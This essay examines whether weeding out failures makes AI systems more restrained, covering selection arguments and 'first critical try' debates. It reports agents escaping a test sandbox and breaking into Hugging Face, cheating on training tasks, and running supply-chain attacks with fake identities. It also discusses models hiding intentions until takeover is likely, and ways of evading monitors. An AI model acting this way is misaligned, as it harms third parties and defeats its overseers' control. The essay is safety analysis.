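A failure can teach restraint only if it is bad enough to notice and mild enough to survive. A bettor who stakes half his money and loses can stake less next time. One who stakes everything and loses cannot bet again, and one who stakes everything and wins has learned that staking everything works. Even a survivable failure may not be enough, since the American banks that suffered most in 1998 tended to suffer again a decade later.

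Copying can spread restraint much faster, because a thousand observers may learn from one visible failure without losing anything themselves. How well this works depends on how well they understand the failure. If a bank collapses because it borrowed too much, but its rivals blame its lavish headquarters, they may move to cheaper offices and keep borrowing. Managers may also never hear of a failure, since most of the firms they see are survivors.

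The routes can combine. The philosopher Tim Lewens described a trait that develops in an individual only if enough of its neighbours have it, while selection keeps the trait common among those neighbours. Banking might work like this. If reckless banks have failed and the remaining ones are careful, a young banker may become careful by working among them, even if her colleagues have never had a scare themselves. She might lose that restraint if she moved to a city where bankers take more risks.

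A researcher can find out which route produced a unit's restraint by looking for units that had only one of the three influences. If restraint is inherited, a new branch of a cautious old bank, opened in a country where no one remembers a bank failure, should be careful from the first day, unlike an unrelated bank that opens next door. If both become careful only after a third bank fails, they are probably copying.

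### Old caution at a new table

A disposition may be real, inherited and well tested, yet suit only the conditions in which it was tested. One possible case is probability matching, the habit of guessing heads 60% of the time when a coin lands heads 60% of the time. This habit is right on 52% of flips (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while always guessing heads is right on 60%. Experimenters have observed the habit in people and other animals for more than half a century, with some exceptions.

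Brennan and Lo show when selection would have favored types that don't always make the choice with the best average result. Suppose one choice brings three offspring in 60% of generations and none in the rest, while another brings none in that 60% and three in the rest. A type that always makes the first choice has the most offspring on average but dies out in the first bad generation. The type that grows fastest in the long run makes the first choice 60% of the time. *To maximize or randomize?* reports an experiment with live players, based on the idea that people may carry this habit over from shared dangers to games in which each player's result is independent. The habit could also have other causes. In the experiment's coin game, 41 of the 61 players bet on tails at least once, and those who bet on tails most often tended to do so after a run of heads, which suggests they mistakenly believed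 tails was due.

The opposite mismatch, in which old caution is too weak for a new danger, is worse for the agent. For example, a bettor comes from a family that has staked a fifth of its wealth on one coin at a time for a hundred generations. She moves to a city where the house flips four coins each round, all with the same 60% chance of heads as the old ones. Her rule allows her to stake a fifth of her wealth on each coin, so she puts 80% of it at risk every round.

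If the coins land independently, she does better than her ancestors. Heads on one coin often makes up for tails on another, and her wealth typically grows by about 7.5% a round. If all four coins always land the same way, she is in effect staking 80% on a single coin. Her wealth typically shrinks by 25% a round, leaving about 5% of it after ten rounds. Her expected wealth rises by 16% a round in both cases, so she would not see the danger by calculating average returns.

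The bettor and the odds on each coin are the same as before. In the old town, "a fifth on each coin" and "a fifth in total" always led to the same bet, so bettors who followed either rule survived equally often, and elimination could not favour one rule over the other. We can learn which rule she follows only from her first round with more than one coin, not from her record at the old table, however long it is.

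## Is elimination making AI systems more restrained today?

AI developers replace their models every few months and discard a great deal in the process, so elimination has many opportunities to shape these systems. Whether it favours restraint depends on what disappears and why.

| What disappears | Who or what removes it | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|
| A way of behaving, during training | The training process, using automatic scores | It scored badly |
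| A candidate model, before release | The developer's staff, after tests | It fell short of the company's standards |
| A released model | The developer | A newer model does more for less money |
| A developer | Customers and investors | It ran out of money |

Overreach makes elimination more likely only if it makes one of these reasons more likely, and whether it does may differ from level to level. The levels also overlap. When training removes a habit, the model survives, so the same event counts as an elimination among habits and as a change within a single model.

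A model overreaches, in the sense used here, if it puts its own continued use at risk or harms the people and computer systems it depends on. Researchers mostly measure how often a model goes beyond its instructions, which isn't always overreach but is easier to observe and is at least a sign that restraint is missing.

### Natural selection or domestication?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection would push AI systems away from restraint. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

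1. Natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its traits and spreads at different rates, whether or not it is alive.
2. AI systems meet these conditions. Companies build many versions, base new ones on those that did well and drop the rest.
3. Companies under competition hand over more work and more decisions to whichever systems give them an edge, even if people lose some control as a result.
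4. The systems that spread will therefore tend to have selfish traits, meaning traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense.

A system can be selfish in this sense without wanting anything. If it helps engineers build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well, it counts as selfish, because people end up with less control.

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The more closely intelligent agents steer it towards a goal, the less it resembles natural selection in the wild. They compare AI development to domestication. A farmer who gets rid of every dog that bites ends up with gentle dogs, and developers can likewise select for obedience and against aggression. They conclude that even a ruthlessly competitive market may not favour selfish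 systems, so long as people with foresight choose which ones continue.

Proponents of the domestication argument accept that blind selection would be dangerous. In Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, whether in nature or on a computer. A HumanProgress article also warns against letting AI systems evolve in uncontrolled, competitive environments.

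The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which process AI development resembles, and I think the answer depends on the stage. People decide whether to release a model, and they can reject one that behaves badly. In training, a program scores millions of attempts that nobody reads. The developers chose the scoring rule, but it can reward behaviour they didn't intend. Similarly, a farmer who never watched his dogs work and bred them only for how many sheep they brought home might end up with dogs that steal the neighbours' sheep.

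In *The behavioral selection model* (Redwood Research, 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris describe selection in training without relying on the comparison with biology. They argue that we should expect an AI system to have cognitive patterns, such as motivations, that lead it to behave in ways that get those patterns selected. Several kinds of motivation could do this. A system might aim at reward itself, have a patchwork of habits that training happened to reinforce, or pursue an unrelated long-term goal by behaving well in training.

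Selection by behaviour can't distinguish between AI systems that behave alike. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post, points out that systems with nearly identical behaviour in training can act very differently in use, depending on their motivations. It adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI system's motivations might change when the system reflects on them. Tests can also favour systems that are restrained only when someone is watching.

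### When overreach earns the higher score

Developers train models to carry out long tasks largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. If overstepping its limits raises the score, training will make the model do so more often.

OpenAI found that training had rewarded an agent (a model that can use software tools) for overreaching. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 describes a training task in which the agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the setup, got hold of the original and copied it. The scoring program rewarded the copy, which reinforced the behaviour. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent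 gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly.

OpenAI then searched the records of the training runs that had contributed to the model. Cheating had become more common over the runs, although most of it involved finding an answer on a public website or in a file's version history. Probing of the surrounding computer systems also increased during one run. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but more serious ones, such as those containing data the agents weren't supposed to share, increased sharply.

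A simple calculation gives the condition under which training would reduce such behaviour. Let h be the share of tasks that a model solves when it stays within bounds, o the share that it solves by going out of bounds, and c the share of out-of-bounds solutions that monitors catch and leave unrewarded. If training reinforces each approach in proportion to how often it earns a reward, going out of bounds becomes rarer only if

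(1 − c) × o < h

The table assumes that going out of bounds solves 60% of tasks.

| Tasks solved within bounds | Share of out-of-bounds solutions that monitors must catch |
|---|---|
| 60% | None |
| 40% | More than 33% |
| 20% | More than 67% |
| 5% | More than 92% |
| 0% | All of them |

In the 40% case, without monitors, the odds of going out of bounds grow by half in every round of training. A habit that starts in 1% of attempts reaches 37% after ten rounds. Harder tasks require more reliable monitors, and on impossible tasks even one missed case favours the habit.

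Penalties help a great deal. If the penalty for a solution that monitors catch equals the reward for one they miss, catching slightly more than half is enough to make such solutions unrewarding on average, even on impossible tasks. OpenAI says it is extending the use of reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour during training, which could both catch more cases and penalise them.

Impossible tasks entered OpenAI's training by accident. In May 2026, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't reach. After a long search for a solution, it tried and failed to break into an internal software service that might have given it access.

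Elimination also needs some restrained behaviour to start from. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that every model it examined sometimes cheated on its cybersecurity tests by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Removing the worst of the models tested would therefore have lowered the average rate of cheating but not brought it to zero.

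### The end of one family of models

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut the agents off from the internet. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a service inside the sandbox and used it to get out. They then looked for the test's solutions at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of its production systems. An internal research prototype carried out most of the activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

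The agents went furthest out of bounds on the hardest tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the sandbox. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

Overreach led to the research prototype's elimination. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. It also locked away the prototype's files. If we treat the prototype and its derivatives as a lineage, OpenAI removed the whole lineage because of what some of its members did.

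The prototype's agents had gone out of bounds before without this happening. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took control of the service they would later use to escape. OpenAI's staff received an alert the next day and traced the activity to the test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the service crashed on 4 July, OpenAI found the intrusion, blocked the route and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents began getting out by a different route the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals the company missed or failed to act on.

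Overreaching therefore put a model at little risk until the damage reached another company. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, similar behaviour is now much more likely to be discovered, though the model may then be corrected in training instead of shut down.

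GPT-5.6 Sol survived, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes it as OpenAI's frontier model for cybersecurity until the next generation arrived in September. OpenAI had run the July test without the safeguards it uses in its products. It found that adding those products' software and standing instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise other systems more than a hundredfold. The model itself was the same, so most of the restraint came from the software and instructions.

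Removing one family of models also leaves in place the training process that produced it. OpenAI found that agents had learned to use improvised message channels during the training of several of its models, including the July prototype. If training keeps producing this habit, shutting down the models that have it will only limit how common it is, as extinction does with self-compatible nightshades.

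### Paused training and a cancelled release

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development for safety reasons. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It had also concluded that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its internal policy, which required a pause at that level.

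According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its large training run on 28 August after meeting new security requirements. It released Astra in early September. On 20 September, an agent in training again got past the controls on internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models a second time (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

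UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that work resumed on 1 October. (It dates the breach to 2 September, which is probably an error.) Three weeks after work resumed, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

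These pauses changed the conditions under which models train, mainly by taking opportunities away, but didn't eliminate any model. An agent's good record under the new conditions is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with an internet connection.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to elimination. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but dropped the plan in late September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. OpenAI thus discarded the model at least partly for overstepping its limits, as Boudry and Friederich would predict.

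But the trait that caused the trouble was close to one OpenAI wanted. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), the company had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to work more independently and not give up easily when blocked. Customers value this persistence in an agent that works unsupervised for hours, but it also means the agent keeps trying when the obstacle is a safety control.

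In one example from OpenAI, an earlier internal model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the public test it was working on told participants to submit them to a website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and submitted them. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use and later restored limited access with new controls. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company had seen no serious circumvention in the first weeks after access was restored.

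GPT-6.1 Astra may also survive in part. The finished model never reached the public, but Origo reports that OpenAI can use its base for further training, which may produce later models. Whether Astra has disappeared depends on whether we count the finished model or its base. The same problem arises when a defeated country's government falls but the country remains.

### Did the next generation hold back more?

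If developers keep removing models that exceed their bounds, newer models should do so less often. The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, is mixed.

OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding tempting routes into the surrounding computer systems. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use those routes in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. (The launch announcement gave 48% for Sol, according to Socket.) In another OpenAI test, Astra never tried to get around a second AI system's refusal to permit an action. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports fewer unauthorised and destructive actions in realistic office tasks.

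AISI tested the same generations in a simulation and found the reverse. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. The targets were outside the task's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used them to argue against accurate security reviews. It still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

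Several features of the AISI test limit the comparison:

- AISI had switched off the classifiers, the filters that are supposed to block such activity, so the rates don't describe the product that customers use.
- The models may have noticed signs that the environment was simulated and behaved differently because of it. AISI considers this the main limitation.
- Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra proposed the attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. A model that starts on an ordinary task might never reach that point.
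- Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The two older models never asked.

Asking for permission is some sign of restraint, but a weak one when the model wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic and then went ahead anyway.

The models also differ in skill. In another AISI exercise, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Suppose both models had attempted a supply-chain attack in 40% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. Sol would then have completed attacks in about 6% of runs and Astra in about 29%, despite being equally restrained. AISI found that Astra engaged in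 a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But part of Sol's better record may reflect inability rather than restraint.

The OpenAI and AISI results are compatible if Astra is more restrained about one kind of action and less restrained about another. OpenAI had a detailed record of the July break-in when it prepared Astra for release, and it tested for a repeat. Safety work aimed at one kind of failure may do little to prevent others, just as surviving rats for centuries did not protect Guam's birds from a snake. This is only one reading, since the tests differed in many other ways.

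To measure what elimination contributed, we would need to run the same tests on the models that OpenAI discarded. The best candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra. If it went out of bounds more often than the models on sale, cancelling it made the released group more restrained. That would still not mean that restraint is rising. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. The newer model more often failed to mention obstacles that it knew about, and showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. On this evidence, the cancellation prevented a decline, and the next release roughly restored the earlier level.

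### What holding back costs a developer

Among AI companies, elimination would favour restraint if those that took more risks with their models failed more often. There is little sign of this in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during the company's own tests. Yet OpenAI was raising money in November at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Bloomberg, although it had postponed its stock market listing until 2027. Anthropic was days away from its own listing.

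Pausing, by contrast, has visible drawbacks. In an August post about securing its research, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Leads over competitors are too short for such delays to be harmless. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) notes that, before GPT-6.2 Astra appeared, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it on a general index while launching at a lower price. The two Astra releases were only eleven weeks apart, so a two-week pause takes up almost a fifth of the time between them. OpenAI also cut its prices per unit of text by 20% with the new model.

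Among AI developers too, overreach gains ground when the extra growth it brings outweighs the added risk of failure. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of failing in a year and otherwise grows by 20%, while one that skips pauses has a 3% chance of failing and otherwise grows by 22%. On average, the careful developer's size is multiplied by 0.98 × 1.20 = 1.176, and the other's by 0.97 × 1.22 = 1.183. The developer that skips pauses therefore gains on the careful one, even though its risk of failure is 50% higher.

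Anthropic's policy changed as we would expect under this pressure. The company had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change may be reasonable for safety as well as for business, since a careful developer that falls behind has less influence on other developers. But it also makes the promise to pause weakest when competitors are close.

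OpenAI's conduct is evidence on the other side. It paused twice and gave up a planned release while its rivals were catching up. Reputation, the threat of regulation and its staff's concerns may all have contributed, and the record doesn't show how much each mattered. OpenAI returned within two months with a stronger and cheaper model, so its restraint delayed it but did not stop it from competing.

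There are also too few leading developers for elimination to reliably favor restraint, since any one might fail because of a bad investment or an unlucky lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said it would make sense to pace development. If they and their main competitors agreed on the same pauses, no company would fall behind the others by keeping to them, and restraint could spread without any developer failing first.

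## Can elimination work when a failure may not be survivable?

When OpenAI shut down the prototype that had helped break into Hugging Face, its engineers could still study the records and change how they trained the next model. A terminal failure allows no such correction, because no agents remain to select from or no observer remains to learn from it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar line in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether those people could recover. A world war with conventional weapons would be endurable in his sense, because humanity could rebuild. A genocide is terminal for the people it destroys. An existential risk is global and terminal. It could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects.

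Bostrom argued that trial and error can't work against existential risks. People learned to handle poisonous foods, epidemics and car accidents because these killed some people and left others to change their habits. Nobody has learned this way from an existential disaster, so institutions and instincts shaped by other dangers may be badly suited to this one. Bostrom concluded that people have to foresee such disasters and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent them.

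Elimination has the same difficulty, because it produces restraint only through failures. In the example of a thousand units, about 439 overreachers had to fail before the restrained share rose from half to 85%. Suppose a small share of those failures would have destroyed every unit, restrained or not.

| Share of overreachers' failures that destroy everything | Chance that the population lasts twenty periods |
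|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |

Populations that survive still end up about 85% restrained. But if one failure in a hundred ends the whole population, almost no populations survive long enough to reach that level.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that advanced AI poses this problem in an acute form. People have to get it right on what he called the "first critical try". He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and an online supplement to it, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. It runs roughly as follows:

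1. Engineers can safely experiment on an AI system that is too weak to overpower humanity. If it misbehaves, they correct it.
2. They cannot do this with a system strong enough to kill everyone. If it tries, nobody is left to correct it.
3. Whatever makes the strong system safe must therefore come from experience with weak ones.
4. The strong system faces a choice that the weak ones never had, because it could really take over.
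5. The safety methods must therefore work the first time, under conditions in which nobody has tested them.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to choosing a dictator. Someone could first make a colleague, Bob, mock dictator of a town and watch whether he abuses his position. But the townspeople can still overpower Bob and refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

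In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky restates the argument with examples from engineering. In 1982, NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. A decade later, NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel vapours leaked and built up during its eleven months in space, then exploded. NASA knew the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced those eleven months in space.

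These cases show that careful people with plenty of relevant experience can fail on a first attempt, but not how likely failure is with AI. Each failure ended a mission, but NASA lost only a probe, learned from the loss and went on to land others.

### Many copies, few independent systems

Elimination works best when there are many units, the damage is local, there is enough time, and the unit that overreached suffers the consequences. Advanced AI may meet none of these conditions.

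A developer can run a million copies of a model, but they all share whatever faults training left in it. Suppose ten AI systems guard one another, and each has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that more than half of the systems are flawed is about 1 in 7,000. If the ten are copies of one model, the chance is 1 in 10. Models from different companies probably fall somewhere in between, because their developers use similar training methods and much of the same text.

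Independent flaws are also not enough if the systems can agree to act together. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, distinguishes four ways AI systems could be in a position to disempower humanity, each of which creates its own first critical try.

| What could disempower humanity | What could keep this from becoming possible |
|---|---|
| One system acting alone | Keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any single system |
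| Several systems acting together by agreement | Relying less on AI to restrain AI; preventing the systems from coordinating |
| Many systems seeking power within a short time, without an agreement | Hard to prevent, because cutting their communication doesn't help |
| Many systems seeking power over a long time, without an agreement | Noticing and correcting each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people can and should try to ensure that no single system could ever take over. But stopping an extremely capable AI hacker might require equally capable AI guards, and the guards and hacker together might be able to take over even if none could alone. Preventing them from communicating might help, although OpenAI's agents had already improvised a message board by July 2026. Even systems that can't communicate could respond to the same event, such as a war that weakens human institutions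 or one system's visible attempt at power, which might prompt others to act too.

Yudkowsky thinks it hopeless to rely on rival superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human, to keep one another in check. He expects them to negotiate a deal that serves them all and leaves people out. That prediction is much more contestable than his other point, that people would get only one real test of the arrangement. A balance among less capable systems may hold for years and then break down when one of them discovers a new way to coordinate.

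Damage from ordinary AI failures has mostly stayed local. An agent that deletes a company's files harms that company, while its competitors can carry on. The takeover that Yudkowsky fears would harm everyone, including people who had never used AI and developers who had refused to build anything dangerous. Restrained and reckless developers would disappear together, so elimination would not leave a higher proportion of restrained ones.

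This also weakens the incentive to be careful. Bostrom notes that reducing existential risk is a global public good, because everybody benefits from it, whoever provides it. A developer that takes a risk with everyone's lives may keep most of the profit while bearing only a small part of the expected harm. It can take that risk without malice or ignorance if it counts its own losses more heavily than those of eight billion other people.

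Elimination may not remove the system that overreaches. If an AI takeover succeeds, the humans lose and the system survives, so only failed attempts expose systems to elimination. Suppose developers start with equal numbers of three kinds of system. The first never seeks power, the second seeks it at any opportunity, and the third waits until success is almost certain. Testing and early incidents remove the second kind. Half of the remaining systems would still take over if they could, although nobody has seen them try.

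The last condition is that people have enough time between recognising a dangerous habit and meeting a system on which it could be fatal. This matters more than the number of rounds of elimination before any system could take over, which may be large because developers release new models every few months. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the change from AI with a large impact on the world to a world transformed beyond recognition would more likely take years than decades, with a real chance that it takes months. Christiano is one of Yudkowsky's best-known critics, but they agree on some of this.

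A gradual process can still be too fast to correct. Yudkowsky's example is the German invasion of France in 1940. The French army had built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, based on what it had learned in the First World War. It expected the forested Ardennes to delay an attacker long enough for it to bring up troops. German units crossed one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between crossings. France regained its independence four years later, but humanity could not recover from a failure that left no survivors.

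### Many attempts before the last one

Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but he thinks people can learn a good deal before it. Researchers can reproduce small versions of the problem, compare methods on them and use ordinary trial and error. He worries that nothing forces developers to do this well. A company can build a valuable product without solving the deeper safety problem, so the market will not stop it from going further. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

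He also rejects the idea that AI will leap suddenly from weak to strong. Developers train models continuously as their abilities grow, so safety methods would need to keep working through many small changes. Before any system can overpower humanity with a spectacular new technology, less capable ones will probably have caused serious harm by ordinary means or greatly accelerated research, including safety research. A system that hides its abilities so that it can strike later would also do worse in training, which rewards impressive performance.

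Like Boudry and Friederich, Christiano prefers to compare training to animal breeding rather than natural selection. He expects that people deliberately bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably show those traits across the range of present human behaviour. The process might break down only at abilities far beyond those of humans. This is a thought experiment, but it gives a reason to think a selected disposition might carry over to somewhat more capable systems.

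An alignment researcher makes a related reply in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, revising the story about Bob. He says there would really be many Bobs, each more capable than the last, and people would give them real responsibilities. One would do an intern's work, later ones would manage teams, and eventually one might run a town and then a province. For the argument to work, all of them would have to hide their bad intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He finds this very unlikely. If humanity fails, he expects it to have had "many shots and missed them all".

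This objection is serious, and the incidents of 2026 support part of it. Models did overreach before they could take over the world, in ways people could detect. But several participants answered that early failures test only the early systems. Each time developers catch a model scheming, they can improve their monitoring and train the next one differently. If those changes leave a gap, developers may discover it only when a model can take over, and then they can't try again.

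Yudkowsky agrees that learning from weaker systems helps, but claims it won't help enough. Critics in the discussion of his 2026 essay replied that whether it helps enough is a quantitative question, which his historical examples can't answer. One of them, Sam Marks, describes a finite series of levels of AI capability, each with some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. That chance depends on what people have learned from earlier levels, and the series ends when AI systems can be relied on to handle the danger from then on.

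A calculation shows how much depends on the learning. Suppose there are ten levels, and the risk at the first is 5%.

- If lessons halve the risk at each new level, humanity has about a 90% chance of getting through all ten.
- If lessons only keep pace with the growing danger, so that the risk stays at 5%, the chance is 60%.
- If the danger outruns them and the risk grows by a fifth at each level, it is 24%.

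Many small steps therefore help only if people learn fast enough between them. A single large step with a risk of 10% would be about as safe as the first series and much safer than the other two. Nobody has measured how the risk changes from one level to the next, so we can't tell from the calculation which series is right. A contribution to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* also describes a possible exception to gradual progress, in which a way of generating much better training data makes capabilities jump.

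A Lawfare review of the 2025 book calls its thesis unproven for similar reasons. The thesis depends on how hard AI is to align, whether a misaligned system would succeed against humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Elimination is mostly relevant to the last of these, but its value depends on the other two. If alignment turns out to be easy, developers may need only a few failures to learn it.

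### Will people learn from a disaster they survive?

In AI policy, a warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that leads to action. Yudkowsky and Soares ask in *Will there be warning shots?* how much good one would do, and compare AI with spaceflight. In 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal on the ground. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes, including damaged wiring, flammable materials and a pure oxygen atmosphere. Six of the seven later Moon-landing missions succeeded.

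Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that AI developers, by contrast, respond to strange behaviour mainly by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare. OpenAI's investigation a year later went further by tracing the overreaching to particular training tasks that had rewarded it. In that respect it resembled an air-crash inquiry. But finding which tasks rewarded a habit doesn't show how the model represents that habit internally, and knowing that would be closer to what NASA knew about its wires.

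People can also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist used an AI system to make a biological weapon, developers might say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that governments did not ban the riskiest virus research after COVID-19, even though many experts thought a laboratory accident might have caused the pandemic. After an AI disaster on that scale, people might likewise argue about its cause while development continued.

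They also doubt that the harm from AI will increase in proportion to its abilities. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. This is plausible for a takeover, which either succeeds or doesn't, but less so for cyberattacks, fraud or biological weapons, which can do some damage even when they only partly succeed. We may therefore get much better warning of some kinds of disaster than of others.

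### When is a small failure a sample of a large one?

Bostrom gives an example in which small events help to predict one that would destroy humanity. Small meteors hit the Earth often enough for scientists to study how the frequency of impacts falls with size, which helps them estimate the risk from a large asteroid. This works because the same physical process produces both small and large impacts, and the timing of a large one doesn't depend on whether people are watching for it. Bostrom adds that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

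An AI system might wait. Suppose it gains an amount G if it takes over, loses an amount L if people catch it trying, and has a probability p of success. It expects to benefit from trying only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which means that p must exceed L/(G + L). If being caught costs it nine times as much as success would bring, it tries only when its chance is above 90%. Researchers could run 3,000 tests in which the chance is 50% and see no attempt. By the usual statistical rule, they could be 95% confident that the rate in such tests is below 0.1%. They would still know nothing about what happens at 95%.

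Several things would make small failures more informative:

- The small and large failures have the same cause. A model that deletes files because it misunderstands an instruction tells researchers little about one that would deliberately disable its monitors.
- Its behaviour doesn't depend on the size of the opportunity, or researchers know how it does. They could vary the apparent chance of success and see whether attempts become more common.
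- There are failures of many sizes. A trend over five increases in capability is better evidence than one comparison between a toy model and a commercial one.
- Remedies also work on tests that their designers haven't seen. A model might otherwise learn to avoid only the failures that led to its last correction.
- Researchers predict the next model's failures before they test it. If they keep being wrong about small steps, they have little reason to trust their forecast of the decisive one.

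The last check is probably the most useful, because it measures how well lessons transfer rather than assuming they do. But it has the same limit as the others. Ten correct predictions about models that could not take over don't test whether the lessons transfer to a model that could.

Researchers can also try to simulate the missing condition by giving a model false evidence that it can escape or disable its operators, and watching what it does. Nobody dies if the model acts on that evidence, and researchers can repeat the test thousands of times. These tests substitute for some real failures, because developers could discard a model that tries to escape or disable its operators before it has a real opportunity.

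Yudkowsky and Soares object that a test with a fake weapon covers only models that the fake can fool. A more capable model may examine the weapon closely and recognise that it's fake, or build a real one. If researchers train the weaker model to refuse, they have to assume that this training will still work on the more capable one. They might read a model's internal states to see whether it believes the test is real, but then they rely on a theory of how those states relate to its behaviour, and that theory has been tested only on weaker models.

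The objection is strongest when a model passes the test. A model that overreaches in a simulation has shown a fault even though the opportunity wasn't real, but one that holds back may be restrained or may have noticed the simulation. Simulations are therefore better for finding systems to reject than for showing that the rest are safe. They also become less useful if developers keep training against the same tests, because the training may stop a model from overreaching in those tests without removing its motive to overreach.

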